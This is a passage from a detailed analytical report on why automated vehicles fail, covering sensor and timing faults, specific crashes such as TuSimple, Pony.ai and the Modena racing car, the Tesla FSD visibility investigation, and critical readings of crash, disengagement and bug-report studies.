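The position error from a misaligned sensor grows with the distance to the object, not with the vehicle's speed. If a lidar points 1 degree to the left of the direction in its calibration file, the software places an object at distance d too far to one side by d × tan(1°). The error is about 0.87 metres at 50 metres and 1.75 metres at 100 metres. The larger error is half the width of a 3.5-metre lane, so a car stopped in the lane can appear to be on the hard shoulder.

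Vertical errors can be worse for a camera that estimates distance from the point where an object meets the road. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the base of a car 50 metres away appears 1.72 degrees below the horizon. If a knock tilts the camera 1 degree downward and nobody recalibrates it, the software measures 0.72 degrees and calculates a distance of about 120 metres. If the tilt is 1 degree upward, the calculated distance is about 32 metres. A system with lidar can catch the discrepancy because lidar measures distance directly.

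A misaligned sensor still delivers every frame on time, and each frame looks normal. The fault shows only when the software compares that sensor's data with another's or with a map.

### Dropped frames and overloaded processors

When a camera frame goes missing, tracking software usually estimates each object's position by assuming that it kept moving as before. This works for one missing frame but poorly for ten. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb at the start of a one-second gap, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres while its software still places the pedestrian on the pavement.

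An overloaded processor can cause longer delays than a faulty camera. Suppose frames arrive every 100 milliseconds and the perception software needs 110 milliseconds to process each one. If it processes them in order, every frame waits 10 milliseconds longer than the one before. After ten seconds the software is one second behind, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time. If the software always takes the newest frame instead, it skips about one frame in eleven, but its results are never more than roughly 210 milliseconds old. Some algorithms take longer when there are more objects to process, so the delay can be worst at a crowded junction.

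Engineers guard against such faults with watchdogs, separate programs or chips that raise an alarm when another part stops responding in time. A watchdog that only counts messages would miss the growing queue, because the overloaded software still delivers a result every 110 milliseconds. To detect the queue, the watchdog has to compare the current time with the time when each result's data was captured.

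### A stale command at 65 miles per hour

The same comparison applies to commands, and the lack of it probably contributed to a crash on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, on 6 April 2022. A truck fitted with self-driving technology from the American company TuSimple was travelling at 65 miles per hour with a safety driver and an engineer aboard. When they tried to engage the automated driving system, the truck veered left and hit a concrete barrier. No one was injured.

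The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) describes an internal company report on the accident's cause. According to that report, a person in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the system carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that it should have erased. At a steady 65 miles per hour, the truck would have covered about 4.4 kilometres in that time.

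TuSimple gave a different account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, as quoted in Land Line's *TuSimple incident prompts lawsuit* (2022). The company said the truck's control unit had not been initialised and turned the steering left when the crew tried to engage the system. TuSimple called this human error. It also argued that the crash did not need reporting because the automated system had not been operating in the 30 seconds before contact.

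The two accounts are compatible, because an uninitialised unit could still hold an old command. But the account given to the regulator leaves out the old command that explains why the wheel turned.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that it was misleading to blame the crash entirely on a person, because common safeguards would have prevented it. The system should have refused to engage while it was not working properly. It should have ignored any command more than a couple of hundredths of a second old, which is the time the truck takes to move about 0.6 metres. And it should never have allowed such a sharp turn at 65 miles per hour.

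Any one of these safeguards could have prevented the crash, so the single-change test gives several answers. If TuSimple's design required the code to erase old commands and it didn't, a conventional software fault caused the crash. If no one had specified a maximum age for commands, the cause was a design error. The internal report points to the first explanation, while the researchers' criticism points to the second.

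As a fix, TuSimple announced a lock that prevents anyone from engaging the system unless it is fully functional. This would block the same sequence of events. But unless commands also had an age limit, the lock would not stop a stale command in a system that had already passed its health check. According to The Truckers Report, TuSimple later said that the federal truck regulator had cleared it and imposed no penalties, but that outcome concerns compliance and doesn't show which account of the cause is complete.

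### A false alarm that shut the system down

A health check can cause a crash by reporting a fault that does not exist. On 28 October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai was driving in Fremont, California, when its software checked its location. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) explains that the check treated a tiny rounding error as a location mismatch and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a small street sign on the median. No one was injured.

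Rounding errors arise because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test for whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. Programmers normally avoid the problem by accepting any difference below a tolerance, which for a car's position might be a centimetre. Pony.ai did not specify in its filing exactly what comparison its code made, but it described the discrepancy as immaterial to the car's operation.

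Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected vehicles the next day. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December (Claims Journal, 2022). The following February, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it considered the software defective and asked for a recall. According to *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software* (Hope, 2022), the recall was the first of an automated driving system.

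This is one of the clearest public cases of a conventional software fault. The location was right, and more training data would have made no difference. The false alarm did damage only because of the shutdown that followed. A car at 54 km/h covers up to 37 metres in two and a half seconds. If it had kept steering along its last safe path while it braked, the alarm would probably have caused only an unnecessary stop. The remedy in the filing covers only the rounding check. If Pony.ai left the shutdown procedure unchanged, a false alarm from another check could have had the same result.

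False alarms are hard to avoid in a large fleet. A check that runs ten times a second and is wrong once in 10 million runs gives a false alarm every 278 hours of driving. Across 1,000 cars on the road, that is one every 17 minutes. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, but then it will miss more real faults.

### The racing car at Modena

In May 2019, an autonomous racing car with nobody inside ran off the track at Modena in Italy and hit a tyre barrier at about 60 km/h. The Technical University of Munich team that wrote its software recovered the logs and published an unusually complete account in *Autonomous Driving* (Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues, 2019). A setting changed too late because the software had the wrong location for the change. The late change made the crash look like a timing fault, but the logs let the team rule out a runtime error, as well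 as a broken sensor.

The car's planner calculated its speed from a limit on grip:

(|a₁| / a₁,max)ᵇ + (|a₂| / a₂,max)ᵇ ≤ 1

Here a₁ is braking or acceleration, a₂ is sideways acceleration in a corner, and b is between 1 and 2. The formula represents how a tyre shares its grip between braking and turning. The team had set both maximum values at 13.5 metres per second squared after test runs at 100 km/h, with slightly lower limits for faster runs. A scale factor then reduced these limits on each lap. It was 0.8 to warm the tyres, then 0.9, then 0.925 for the timed lap, and 0.8 again to cool down.

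The change back to 0.8 was meant to happen at the start/finish line, but the software made it at the last point of the map, which the team had assumed was the same place. At Modena, the map ended at the pit lane exit, roughly 170 metres past the line and close to the first corner. The mistake had not shown up in earlier runs because the car always stopped before the pit entry.

The top speed on the timed lap was 198 km/h, and the car had previously taken the corner at 65 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking in a straight line from the first speed to the second takes about 108 metres with the limit at 0.925 × 13.5 and about 125 metres at 0.8 × 13.5. The planner therefore lost about 17 metres of braking distance when it had very little to spare. Betz and colleagues likewise concluded that the change came only a few metres too late for the car to slow down enough.

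The formula then made things worse. With b = 2 and a limit of 10.8 metres per second squared, a corner that requires 9 leaves about 6 for braking, and one that requires 10.8 leaves none. As the car turned in, the planner commanded less and less braking, and at around 100 km/h it commanded none, although the tyres still had grip left. The car slid wide into the gravel. Sideways force grows with the square of the speed, so taking the same path at 100 km/h needs about 2.4 times the grip that it needs at 65 km/h.

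As a safety layer, the planner also produced an emergency trajectory at every step. It followed the same path but braked to a standstill as quickly as possible. The controller would switch to it if messages from the planner stopped for 300 milliseconds, if the sensor data could not be combined, if the car began to slide, or if it strayed 3 metres from its path. At Modena the messages arrived on time, but their content was wrong. By the time the car was 3 metres off its path, it could not have stopped in time even using all its available grip.

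The emergency trajectory was no help in any case, because the same scale factor limited its braking. Its limits were originally unscaled, but at an earlier event in Spain the planner had produced impossible speeds when it followed another car and switched between scaled and unscaled limits. The team scaled both as a quick fix and did not track the issue afterwards.

In the five-cause scheme, the misplaced change is a conventional software fault, because the code did not do what the team intended. The shared scale factor and the late switch to the emergency trajectory are design errors. The team moved the change to the real line, let the emergency trajectory use full grip again and halved the 3-metre threshold. It also made the controller check that every trajectory it receives is physically possible, reasoning that checking a result is easier than producing a correct one.

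Road cars seldom drive this close to the limit of their tyres, so the same mistake would usually have been harmless in one. The gap in testing is still relevant to road cars. The software had been tested for about 20 days on the real vehicle and extensively in simulation, but never with this combination of track layout and settings.

### Sensors that work but cannot see

A camera can deliver every frame on time, perfectly aligned, and still record very little. In fog, the contrast of an object falls exponentially with distance d:

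C(d) = C₀e^(−βd)

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 metres means that β is about 0.03 per metre. In the overturned-trailer example, the car had to decide to stop when it was 65 metres away. About 14 percent of the contrast remains at that distance in this fog.

Glare pushes a camera's pixels to their maximum value, and once a vehicle and the sky behind it both reach that maximum, they look the same in the image. Radar is much less sensitive to fog, dust and sunlight, but it gives a coarser picture.

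The most important public case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced what the agency calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The system allegedly fails to do so in conditions such as glare and airborne dust.

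The agency has linked nine crashes to the problem, including a fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes it reviewed, the system gave no warning or warned only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

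NHTSA is still gathering evidence in the investigation, which it opened in October 2024 on the basis of four crash reports. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more detailed phase that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency is examining six more incidents. In July, it sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them from 12 August to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, lists the investigation as still an engineering analysis, with no resulting recall.

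The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), shows that many explanations remain open. It requests the size of the training, validation and test datasets for two visibility "failsafes", and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in each. At least part of the detection system therefore appears to be a trained model. If its training data included too few foggy images, that would be a training data gap.

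NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that the system could no longer detect its surroundings properly or that they had to intervene.

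All of this can happen without a malfunction, and the agency's documents identify no broken camera or coding mistake. If the allegations are correct, the case would count as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, but that label does not distinguish between faults in the training data, the choice of sensors and the warning. Training on more foggy images could teach a network to recognise fog, and perhaps to make better use of the 14 percent of contrast that remains, but it could not make a vehicle detectable where the pixels are saturated. Tesla stated in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare, but in July 2026 NHTSA was still asking which cars had it.

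The car could also slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see. With the same reaction time and braking as in the trailer example, a car that can see 40 metres ahead can stop in time from about 69 km/h. This rule would work with any set of sensors, but the car would have to estimate how far it can see, and Tesla's system allegedly fails at a similar task. In a Level 2 car, the driver can slow down instead if they are watching the road.

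### Do redundancy and watchdogs make these faults rarer?

The usual defence against a failed sensor is a second one. Suppose each of two sensors is out of action for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are out for one hour in a million. But if 5 percent of the failures come from something the sensors share, such as a clock, power supply or software setting, both are out for about one hour in 20,000, or 50 times as often. The scale factor at Modena was a shared cause of this kind because it weakened both the normal plan and the emergency plan.

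If a camera and a lidar disagree, at least one has a fault, but the disagreement does not show which. Adding a third sensor can identify the faulty one if only one of the three has failed. But if the lidar and radar get their timestamps from the same faulty clock, they may agree with each other, and a majority vote will then reject the camera's correct data.

Antonante and colleagues developed monitors that run such comparisons across a whole perception system. One version looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results, another calculates which faults are most probable, and a third uses a neural network trained for the task. They also derived how many simultaneous faults such a system can identify with certainty, which depends on its redundancy.

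To test the monitors, Antonante and colleagues recreated several realistic failures in a driving simulator running the Apollo software. Some of the monitors identified faults more accurately than common baseline methods, and they gave enough notice to stop the simulated car before a collision. The monitors typically needed less than five milliseconds, the time a car at 30 metres per second takes to move 15 centimetres. These results are good evidence that checks across the whole system can work, but weaker evidence about late messages and drifting clocks, because the study concentrated on functional insufficiencies. Antonante and colleagues also noted that earlier fault-tolerant designs mostly monitored individual modules.

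What a monitor checks matters as much as how quickly it runs. In tests by Li and colleagues, blank images barely changed the path produced by the planner VAD, so a monitor that checked only the planned path could easily have missed a dead camera. A monitor that checked the list of detected objects would have been much more likely to catch the failure.

Redundancy can also hide a fault, because the car keeps driving normally on its remaining sensors. Suppose a camera fails and its backup sensor breaks down on average once in 10,000 hours. If the company replaces the camera within an hour, the chance of losing the backup in the meantime is one in 10,000. If no alarm goes off and the camera stays dead for 500 hours of driving, the chance is about 5 percent.

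Redundancy and watchdogs therefore probably make crashes from single faults rarer, provided that the system reports each fault it compensates for and someone repairs it. We cannot estimate how much rarer from the crashes described here, because in these cases the safeguards were missing, failed or, for Pony.ai, caused the crash, and a watchdog that stops a car safely leaves no crash to investigate.

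Tesla told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify all crashes with FSD engaged because of limits in its internal data and labelling. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period under investigation.

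## What causes do crash and disengagement reports give?

When a robotaxi is in a serious crash, someone else has usually made the main mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews Waymo's federal reports on 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Each involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone hit a moving Waymo. Two crashes happened around a Waymo without touching it. Fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles during this period.

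The count of four omits crashes to which a Waymo contributed without hitting anything. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI also found two rear-end crashes that may have followed phantom braking (braking for something that is not there) and at least one crash in which the Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone. Adding these to the four gives at least eight crashes, or about one in ten.

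Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covers 45 serious crashes from the preceding six months. The Waymo was stationary in 24 of them, and another vehicle hit it from behind in 7 more.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. If Waymos often braked for no reason, known as phantom braking, other drivers should rear-end them more often than human-driven cars. Phantom braking may still explain some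 individual crashes, but it does not seem to be common enough to raise the overall rate.

Most reported crashes are also minor. The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More than 80 percent caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still. Waymo estimates that in 45 percent of the crashes it has reported to the federal regulator, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Anyone looking for the causes of robotaxi failures in the pooled crash reports will therefore find mostly minor collisions and other people's driving.

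### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automation at Level 2 or above was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Teoh and colleagues explain that the early versions covered any physical contact. The version in force since 16 June 2025 has reporting thresholds closer to those for human drivers who report to the police, so a drop in reports after that date does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The order does not require companies to report their vehicles' mileage. California has had its own crash form for test vehicles since 2014, and it covers any amount of damage.

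One crash can produce several federal reports. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a human in a limited domain, and found that these described only 977 incidents. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported every Cruise crash, and Transdev, the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers, filed reports alongside Waymo's. They then removed about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, because a person was driving, or because they were not really crashes, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 incidents to the police, and that the automated vehicle was unlikely to be the main contributor.

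The narratives in these reports need careful reading. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives rules for people or programs that classify them. Under these rules, a phrase such as "both vehicles sustained damage" establishes only that there was contact. A tow also does not prove that a robotaxi was badly damaged, since an operator may tow a car because an impact moved a sensor or because company policy forbids it to continue the trip. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts its narratives and almost all the other important information in its reports.

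*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined California's disengagement reports from 2022 and 2023. The reporting form had fields for the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who had ended automated driving. Companies described the cause in a free-text field with no set categories. They also decided which takeovers to report. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases in which nothing bad would have followed. Comparisons between companies are therefore unreliable, because a company with few reports may have filtered them more heavily.

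### Where the 64 percent figure comes from

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, published in 2018 by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to count causes in these reports. It analysed California's data for September 2014 to November 2016, when 144 cars drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode and their makers reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that machine-learning systems for perception and control were the primary cause of 64 percent of disengagements. They attributed about 34 percent to the computing system, meaning hardware and ordinary software.

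They reached these figures by matching keywords. After converting the scanned forms to text, they built a dictionary of phrases that companies used and linked each phrase to a tag such as "Software" or "Recognition System". They gave each disengagement the tag that shared the most keywords with its description, or "Unknown" if nothing matched. Each tag belonged to a broader category, either "ML/Design" or "System". The tag for the car's controller went in "ML/Design" if the controller had made a wrong decision and in "System" if it had not responded. Four of their examples show how this worked.

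| Company | Wording in the report | Tag | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | "Software module froze" | Software | System |
| Volkswagen | "watchdog error" | Computer System | System |
| Nissan | "The AV didn't see the lead vehicle" | Recognition System | ML/Design |
| Waymo | "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" | Environment | ML/Design |

The last row shows why "64 percent machine learning" is misleading. The "Environment" tag covers construction zones, emergency vehicles, accidents ahead and reckless drivers. The "Design Bug" tag, in the same category, covers unforeseen situations that the car was not designed to handle. Banerjee and colleagues count undetected roadworks, rain and sun glare as perception problems because the car has to interpret them from sensor data. That fairly describes the function involved, but it does not show that a trained model made a mistake.

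The companies had not disclosed how their systems worked, so Banerjee and colleagues inferred a general design from technical documents. They classified a planner's failure to anticipate another driver as "ML/Design" whether the planner was a neural network or hand-written rules. The category therefore mixes at least three of the five causes: training data gaps, learned shortcuts and design errors.

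A case study by Banerjee and colleagues shows that the reported cause of an event can depend on how the log entry is worded. A Waymo test car decided to yield to a pedestrian at a junction but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and had little choice but to brake, and a car changing lanes behind it hit the Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues give two log entries for such an event, "recklessly behaving road user" and "incorrect behavior prediction". Both would count as "ML/Design", although the first attributes the event to a person and the second to the software.

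The 64 percent also appears to be based on only about a quarter of the 5,328 disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues break down the causes for just five companies, and they set aside Tesla's numbers because almost all of its reports fell under "Unknown". Multiplying each of the other four companies' percentages by its number of reported disengagements gives the following counts.

| Company | Disengagements | ML/Design | System | Unknown |
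|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 502 | 70 | 0 |
| Nissan | 135 | 116 | 19 | 0 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 8 | 216 | 36 |
| Waymo | 464 | 295 | 169 | 0 |
| Total | 1,431 | 921 (64.4%) | 474 (33.1%) | 36 (2.5%) |

Every multiplication gives almost exactly a whole number, which suggests that these are the counts behind the percentages. The total for "ML/Design" matches the published 64 percent, but the same method gives 43 percent for perception and 22 percent for planning and control, where Banerjee and colleagues report about 44 and 20.

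The four companies account for 27 percent of the 5,328 disengagements. Most of the others came from Bosch (2,067) and Mercedes-Benz (1,360), which have no published breakdown. The "ML/Design" share of all the disengagements could therefore be anywhere from 17 percent, if none of the others belonged in that category, to 90 percent, if all of them did.

Even among the four, the result depends heavily on two companies. Delphi supplied more than half of the "ML/Design" cases, although it drove less than 2 percent of the miles. Volkswagen supplied nearly half of the "System" cases, and without it the "ML/Design" share would rise to 78 percent. The figure is best read as a summary of how a few companies described their early prototypes, and it is weak evidence of which kind of failure was more common, even at the time.

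### What a language model made of 2,168 crash reports

In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) used a language model instead of keywords. They used the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to classify each federal crash report by whether the automated vehicle had contributed, what the primary cause was, and which part of the system had failed.

Silva and colleagues began with 7,892 reports and removed those with redacted or missing narratives, which left 2,168. This kept nearly all the reports on automated driving systems (1,764 of 1,790) but only 352 of the 2,582 on driver assistance. The results therefore mostly describe robotaxis, and Waymo alone filed 47 percent of the remaining reports. Silva and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. Their data include 172 reports from Transdev, and Teoh and colleagues found that Transdev's reports repeated Waymo's, so they probably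 counted some crashes twice.

The model attributed 1,497 crashes, or 69 percent, primarily to a system failure. It assigned 1,245 of these to perception, 149 to planning, 49 to control, 32 to the handover between car and human, and the remaining 22 to hardware, software and anything else. Silva and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the limits of algorithms that interpret the scene, and that hardware and software malfunctions are rare.

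Perception and planning together account for 64 percent of the 2,168 crashes, which occurred between 2021 and 2025. Banerjee and colleagues coincidentally gave the same figure for machine learning's share of disengagements up to 2016, most of which ended without a collision.

Silva and colleagues had five researchers from their own group review the model's answers on 50 cases. The model was right about whether the automated vehicle was responsible in 86 percent of cases and about the primary cause in 76 percent, but it named the correct subsystem in only 46 percent. The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if even one reviewer accepted it. Reviewers also found that up to 68 percent of cases lacked enough information for a definite judgement about the subsystem.

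The test also included a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the full dataset. For the failed subsystem, that answer would be perception, and the baseline scored 22 percent. This implies that reviewers accepted perception in about 11 of the 50 cases, whereas the model gave it for 57 percent of all crashes. Fifty cases is a small sample, and the baseline got no credit where the reviewers could not settle on an answer. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the model attributes crashes to perception much more often than the narratives justify.

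The published prompt may have encouraged this. It contains one worked example of a system failure, in which a car does not detect a pedestrian, and labels it a perception failure. The model could answer that there was too little information to decide whether the vehicle had contributed, but it had no such option when choosing a subsystem. If a report was vague, the model would probably choose the subsystem in the example.

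The overall share of system failures is also hard to reconcile with what human readers found. About half of the crashes in the dataset were rear-end collisions, and Silva and colleagues argue that late perception or a late decision plausibly contributed to 583 of them. Teoh and colleagues read narratives from the same federal database and concluded that the automated vehicle was seldom the main contributor. The samples overlap only partly, and saying that a vehicle contributed to a crash is a weaker claim than saying it was the main contributor. But narratives rarely include the timings needed to show that a car reacted late, so the human readers' conclusion about fault is more credible.

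### Stock phrases in disengagement reports

Most disengagement reports repeat descriptions used in other reports, so they offer less additional data over crash reports than it seems. Khan and colleagues found that the 14,778 disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 contained only 542 distinct descriptions, or about one for every 27 reports. The car-parts supplier Bosch wrote 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions in 2023, and the other 17 companies wrote the remaining 167.

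Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions by the function that failed. The results changed sharply from one year to the next and depended on whether the researchers counted every report or only distinct descriptions.

| What went wrong | 2022 reports | 2023 reports | 2023 distinct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Perception | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Prediction | 19% | 30% | 11% |
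| Planning | 30% | 9% | 18% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 28% |
| Hardware, software and other system problems | 11% | 24% | 18% |
| Factors outside the system | 2% | 1% | 6% |

The differences between 2022 and 2023 probably reflect changes in each company's share of the reports. It is very unlikely that planning improved so much in a single year while hardware and software got worse. Apple, which was then testing cars in California, filed 73 percent of all reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023. The robotaxi developer Motional filed 135 reports in 2022 and 593 in 2023, and at least 90 percent of them in each year concerned system problems. Motional accounts for about 440 of the 626 additional reports in that category. Khan and colleagues also noticed that companies had changed the prompts they gave test drivers for writing the descriptions.

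The same problem affects the most prominent finding about 2023. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the 312 unique descriptions in that year's 6,584 reports, then counted the reports in each group. He attributed 1,926 disengagements to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan, and he took this as a sign that cars were still far from able to share the road with human drivers. But according to Khan and colleagues, 60 percent of Apple's 3,194 reports that year, or about 1,916, concerned prediction. Nearly all of the 1,926 disengagements may therefore come from a stock phrase in Apple's reports.

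Khan and colleagues state that their categories generally describe functional insufficiencies rather than root causes, because the reports' descriptions contain too little detail. Test drivers initiated 86 percent of the disengagements, in many cases as a precaution, so some reports describe a driver's worry rather than a failure of the car.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing how common malfunctions and insufficiencies are. It classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 using the distinction between the two safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as system faults. In the summary by Khan and colleagues, insufficiencies caused 69 percent and faults 14 percent, the cause was unclear in 9 percent, and in the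 remaining 8 percent the system had correctly handed over control without any hazard.

This ratio depends on what counts as a fault. Fu and colleagues counted one only if the report clearly stated a software, hardware or other systematic fault. If a company wrote that its car had failed to detect a pedestrian, they would count that as an insufficiency, even if the real cause was a lidar scan with the wrong timestamp. They reason that a car's safety monitors often detect faults properly. That is true of many faults, but the monitors on the racing car at Modena did not detect its misplaced setting until it was too late. The true ratio is probably lower than five to one, though the reports cannot show by how much.

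Across these studies, the share of disengagements due to hardware and software was about 34 percent for 2014 to 2016, 14 percent for 2021, 11 percent for 2022 and 24 percent for 2023. Khan and colleagues also cite an analysis of reports from 2014 to 2018 that found a share of 26 percent, after excluding about 147,000 reports from two companies because the wording hardly varied. These numbers do not form a trend, because each covers a different group of companies and uses different definitions.

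### Disengagements that came just before a crash

A disengagement followed by a collision should be more informative than a routine one, since something clearly went wrong. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, reviewed 168 Californian crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself until the impact or until a disengagement shortly before it. Another road user hit the automated vehicle in 92 percent of these crashes. Forty-one of the crashes involved a disengagement, and Song and colleagues looked up the reason for each disengagement.

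| Reason for the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Precaution by the test driver | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned test | 2 |
| Error by the test driver | 1 |

Song and colleagues conclude that problems with perception, hardware or software caused none of the 41 disengagements. Training data gaps or bugs may still have contributed, because an unwanted movement is a failure of the car with no stated cause, and a test driver who takes over as a precaution may be reacting to something the car has just done. In the Waymo case that Banerjee and colleagues described, the driver took over because the car was not stopping for a pedestrian, yet one of the possible log entries gave a reckless road user as the cause.

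The takeover itself can also contribute to a crash. In 68 percent of the 41 cases, the collision was the next event after the disengagement. Often the test driver probably saw the danger and ran out of time, but a driver who brakes suddenly also gives the vehicle behind less time to stop. Short narratives rarely give enough detail to tell these situations apart.

Song and colleagues found that some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the companies' annual disengagement reports, so they had to infer the reasons for those disengagements from the crash reports alone. Their sample is also narrow, since Waymo and Cruise filed 94 percent of the crash reports.

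### Which function failed, and why

The reports are most useful for identifying which function failed. A test driver can see that a car is drifting towards the edge of its lane or not slowing for a cyclist. Engineers who replay the recording can then tell whether the perception system failed to detect the cyclist or the prediction system incorrectly predicted what the cyclist would do.

The company has to investigate further and publish its findings to explain why perception or prediction failed, and the forms did not require this in any detail. Ward reproduces one description from the 2023 reports in which a test driver took over because the car was too close to the lane boundary. The description gives the "root cause" as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could fit any of the five causes.

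None of the studies of these reports has a category for missing or wrongly labelled training data, or for learned shortcuts. Khan and colleagues list 38 detailed factors without including either, and the tags that Banerjee and colleagues used don't cover them. Disengagement and crash reports therefore can't show that most failures come from gaps in training data, however many of them give perception as the cause.

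Some conventional software faults are easier to recognise because they leave a message in the log. When a module freezes or a watchdog raises an alarm, the company can copy that message into its report. A bug that lets the software keep running but gives it wrong positions leaves no such message, and the report will probably describe it as a detection problem. Sensor interface faults are especially likely to be mislabelled in this way. Khan and colleagues found only 22 reports of delayed sensor input among 8,151 with a known cause in 2022, whereas 1,351 cited inaccurate object detection. The descriptions don't show how many of those 1,351 began with late or misaligned data.

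The counts of hardware and software problems are therefore better read as minimums than as estimates, at least for the companies that filed the reports. Nissan was probably right when it reported in 2016 that a software module had frozen. The counts for perception, prediction and planning contain an unknown mixture of all five causes. To separate them, someone has to see the code, the repair or the recorded data, as developers do when they document a bug and investigators do after a fatal crash.

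## What kinds of bugs do developers find in driving software?

The code and repair histories of Apollo and Autoware are public on GitHub, a website where developers propose each change in a "pull request" that shows a title, the altered lines and usually some discussion. Outsiders can read what was wrong and how someone fixed it, which crash and disengagement reports rarely include.

### Apollo and Autoware up to 2019

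Garcia and colleagues searched the titles and tags of pull requests in Apollo and Autoware for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error", and kept those that developers had accepted by July 2019. Two researchers read each request separately, then agreed on a cause, a symptom and a component. This gave 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, although removing duplicates would cut the Autoware count to 211.

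In the published tables, planning had the most bugs, with 27.05 percent of the total, followed by perception with 16.63 percent. The gap is much wider among the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, for example by causing a wrong speed, a bad lane position or a failure to stop.

| Part of the system | All bugs | Bugs that directly affected driving |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 135 | 90 |
| Perception | 83 | 12 |
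| Localization | 57 | 13 |
| Sensor calibration | 22 | 1 |
| Hardware drivers | 18 | 0 |
| Map | 18 | 9 |
| Control and CAN bus | 18 | 6 |
| Prediction | 8 | 7 |
| Tools, documentation and everything else | 140 | 2 |

The count of 12 for perception is probably too low. Another 20 perception bugs crashed the software, which could be dangerous on the road, but Garcia and colleagues found that bug reports rarely include the effect a software crash would have on a moving car. A further 19 stopped developers from compiling or installing the software, so they could not have affected a car in traffic.

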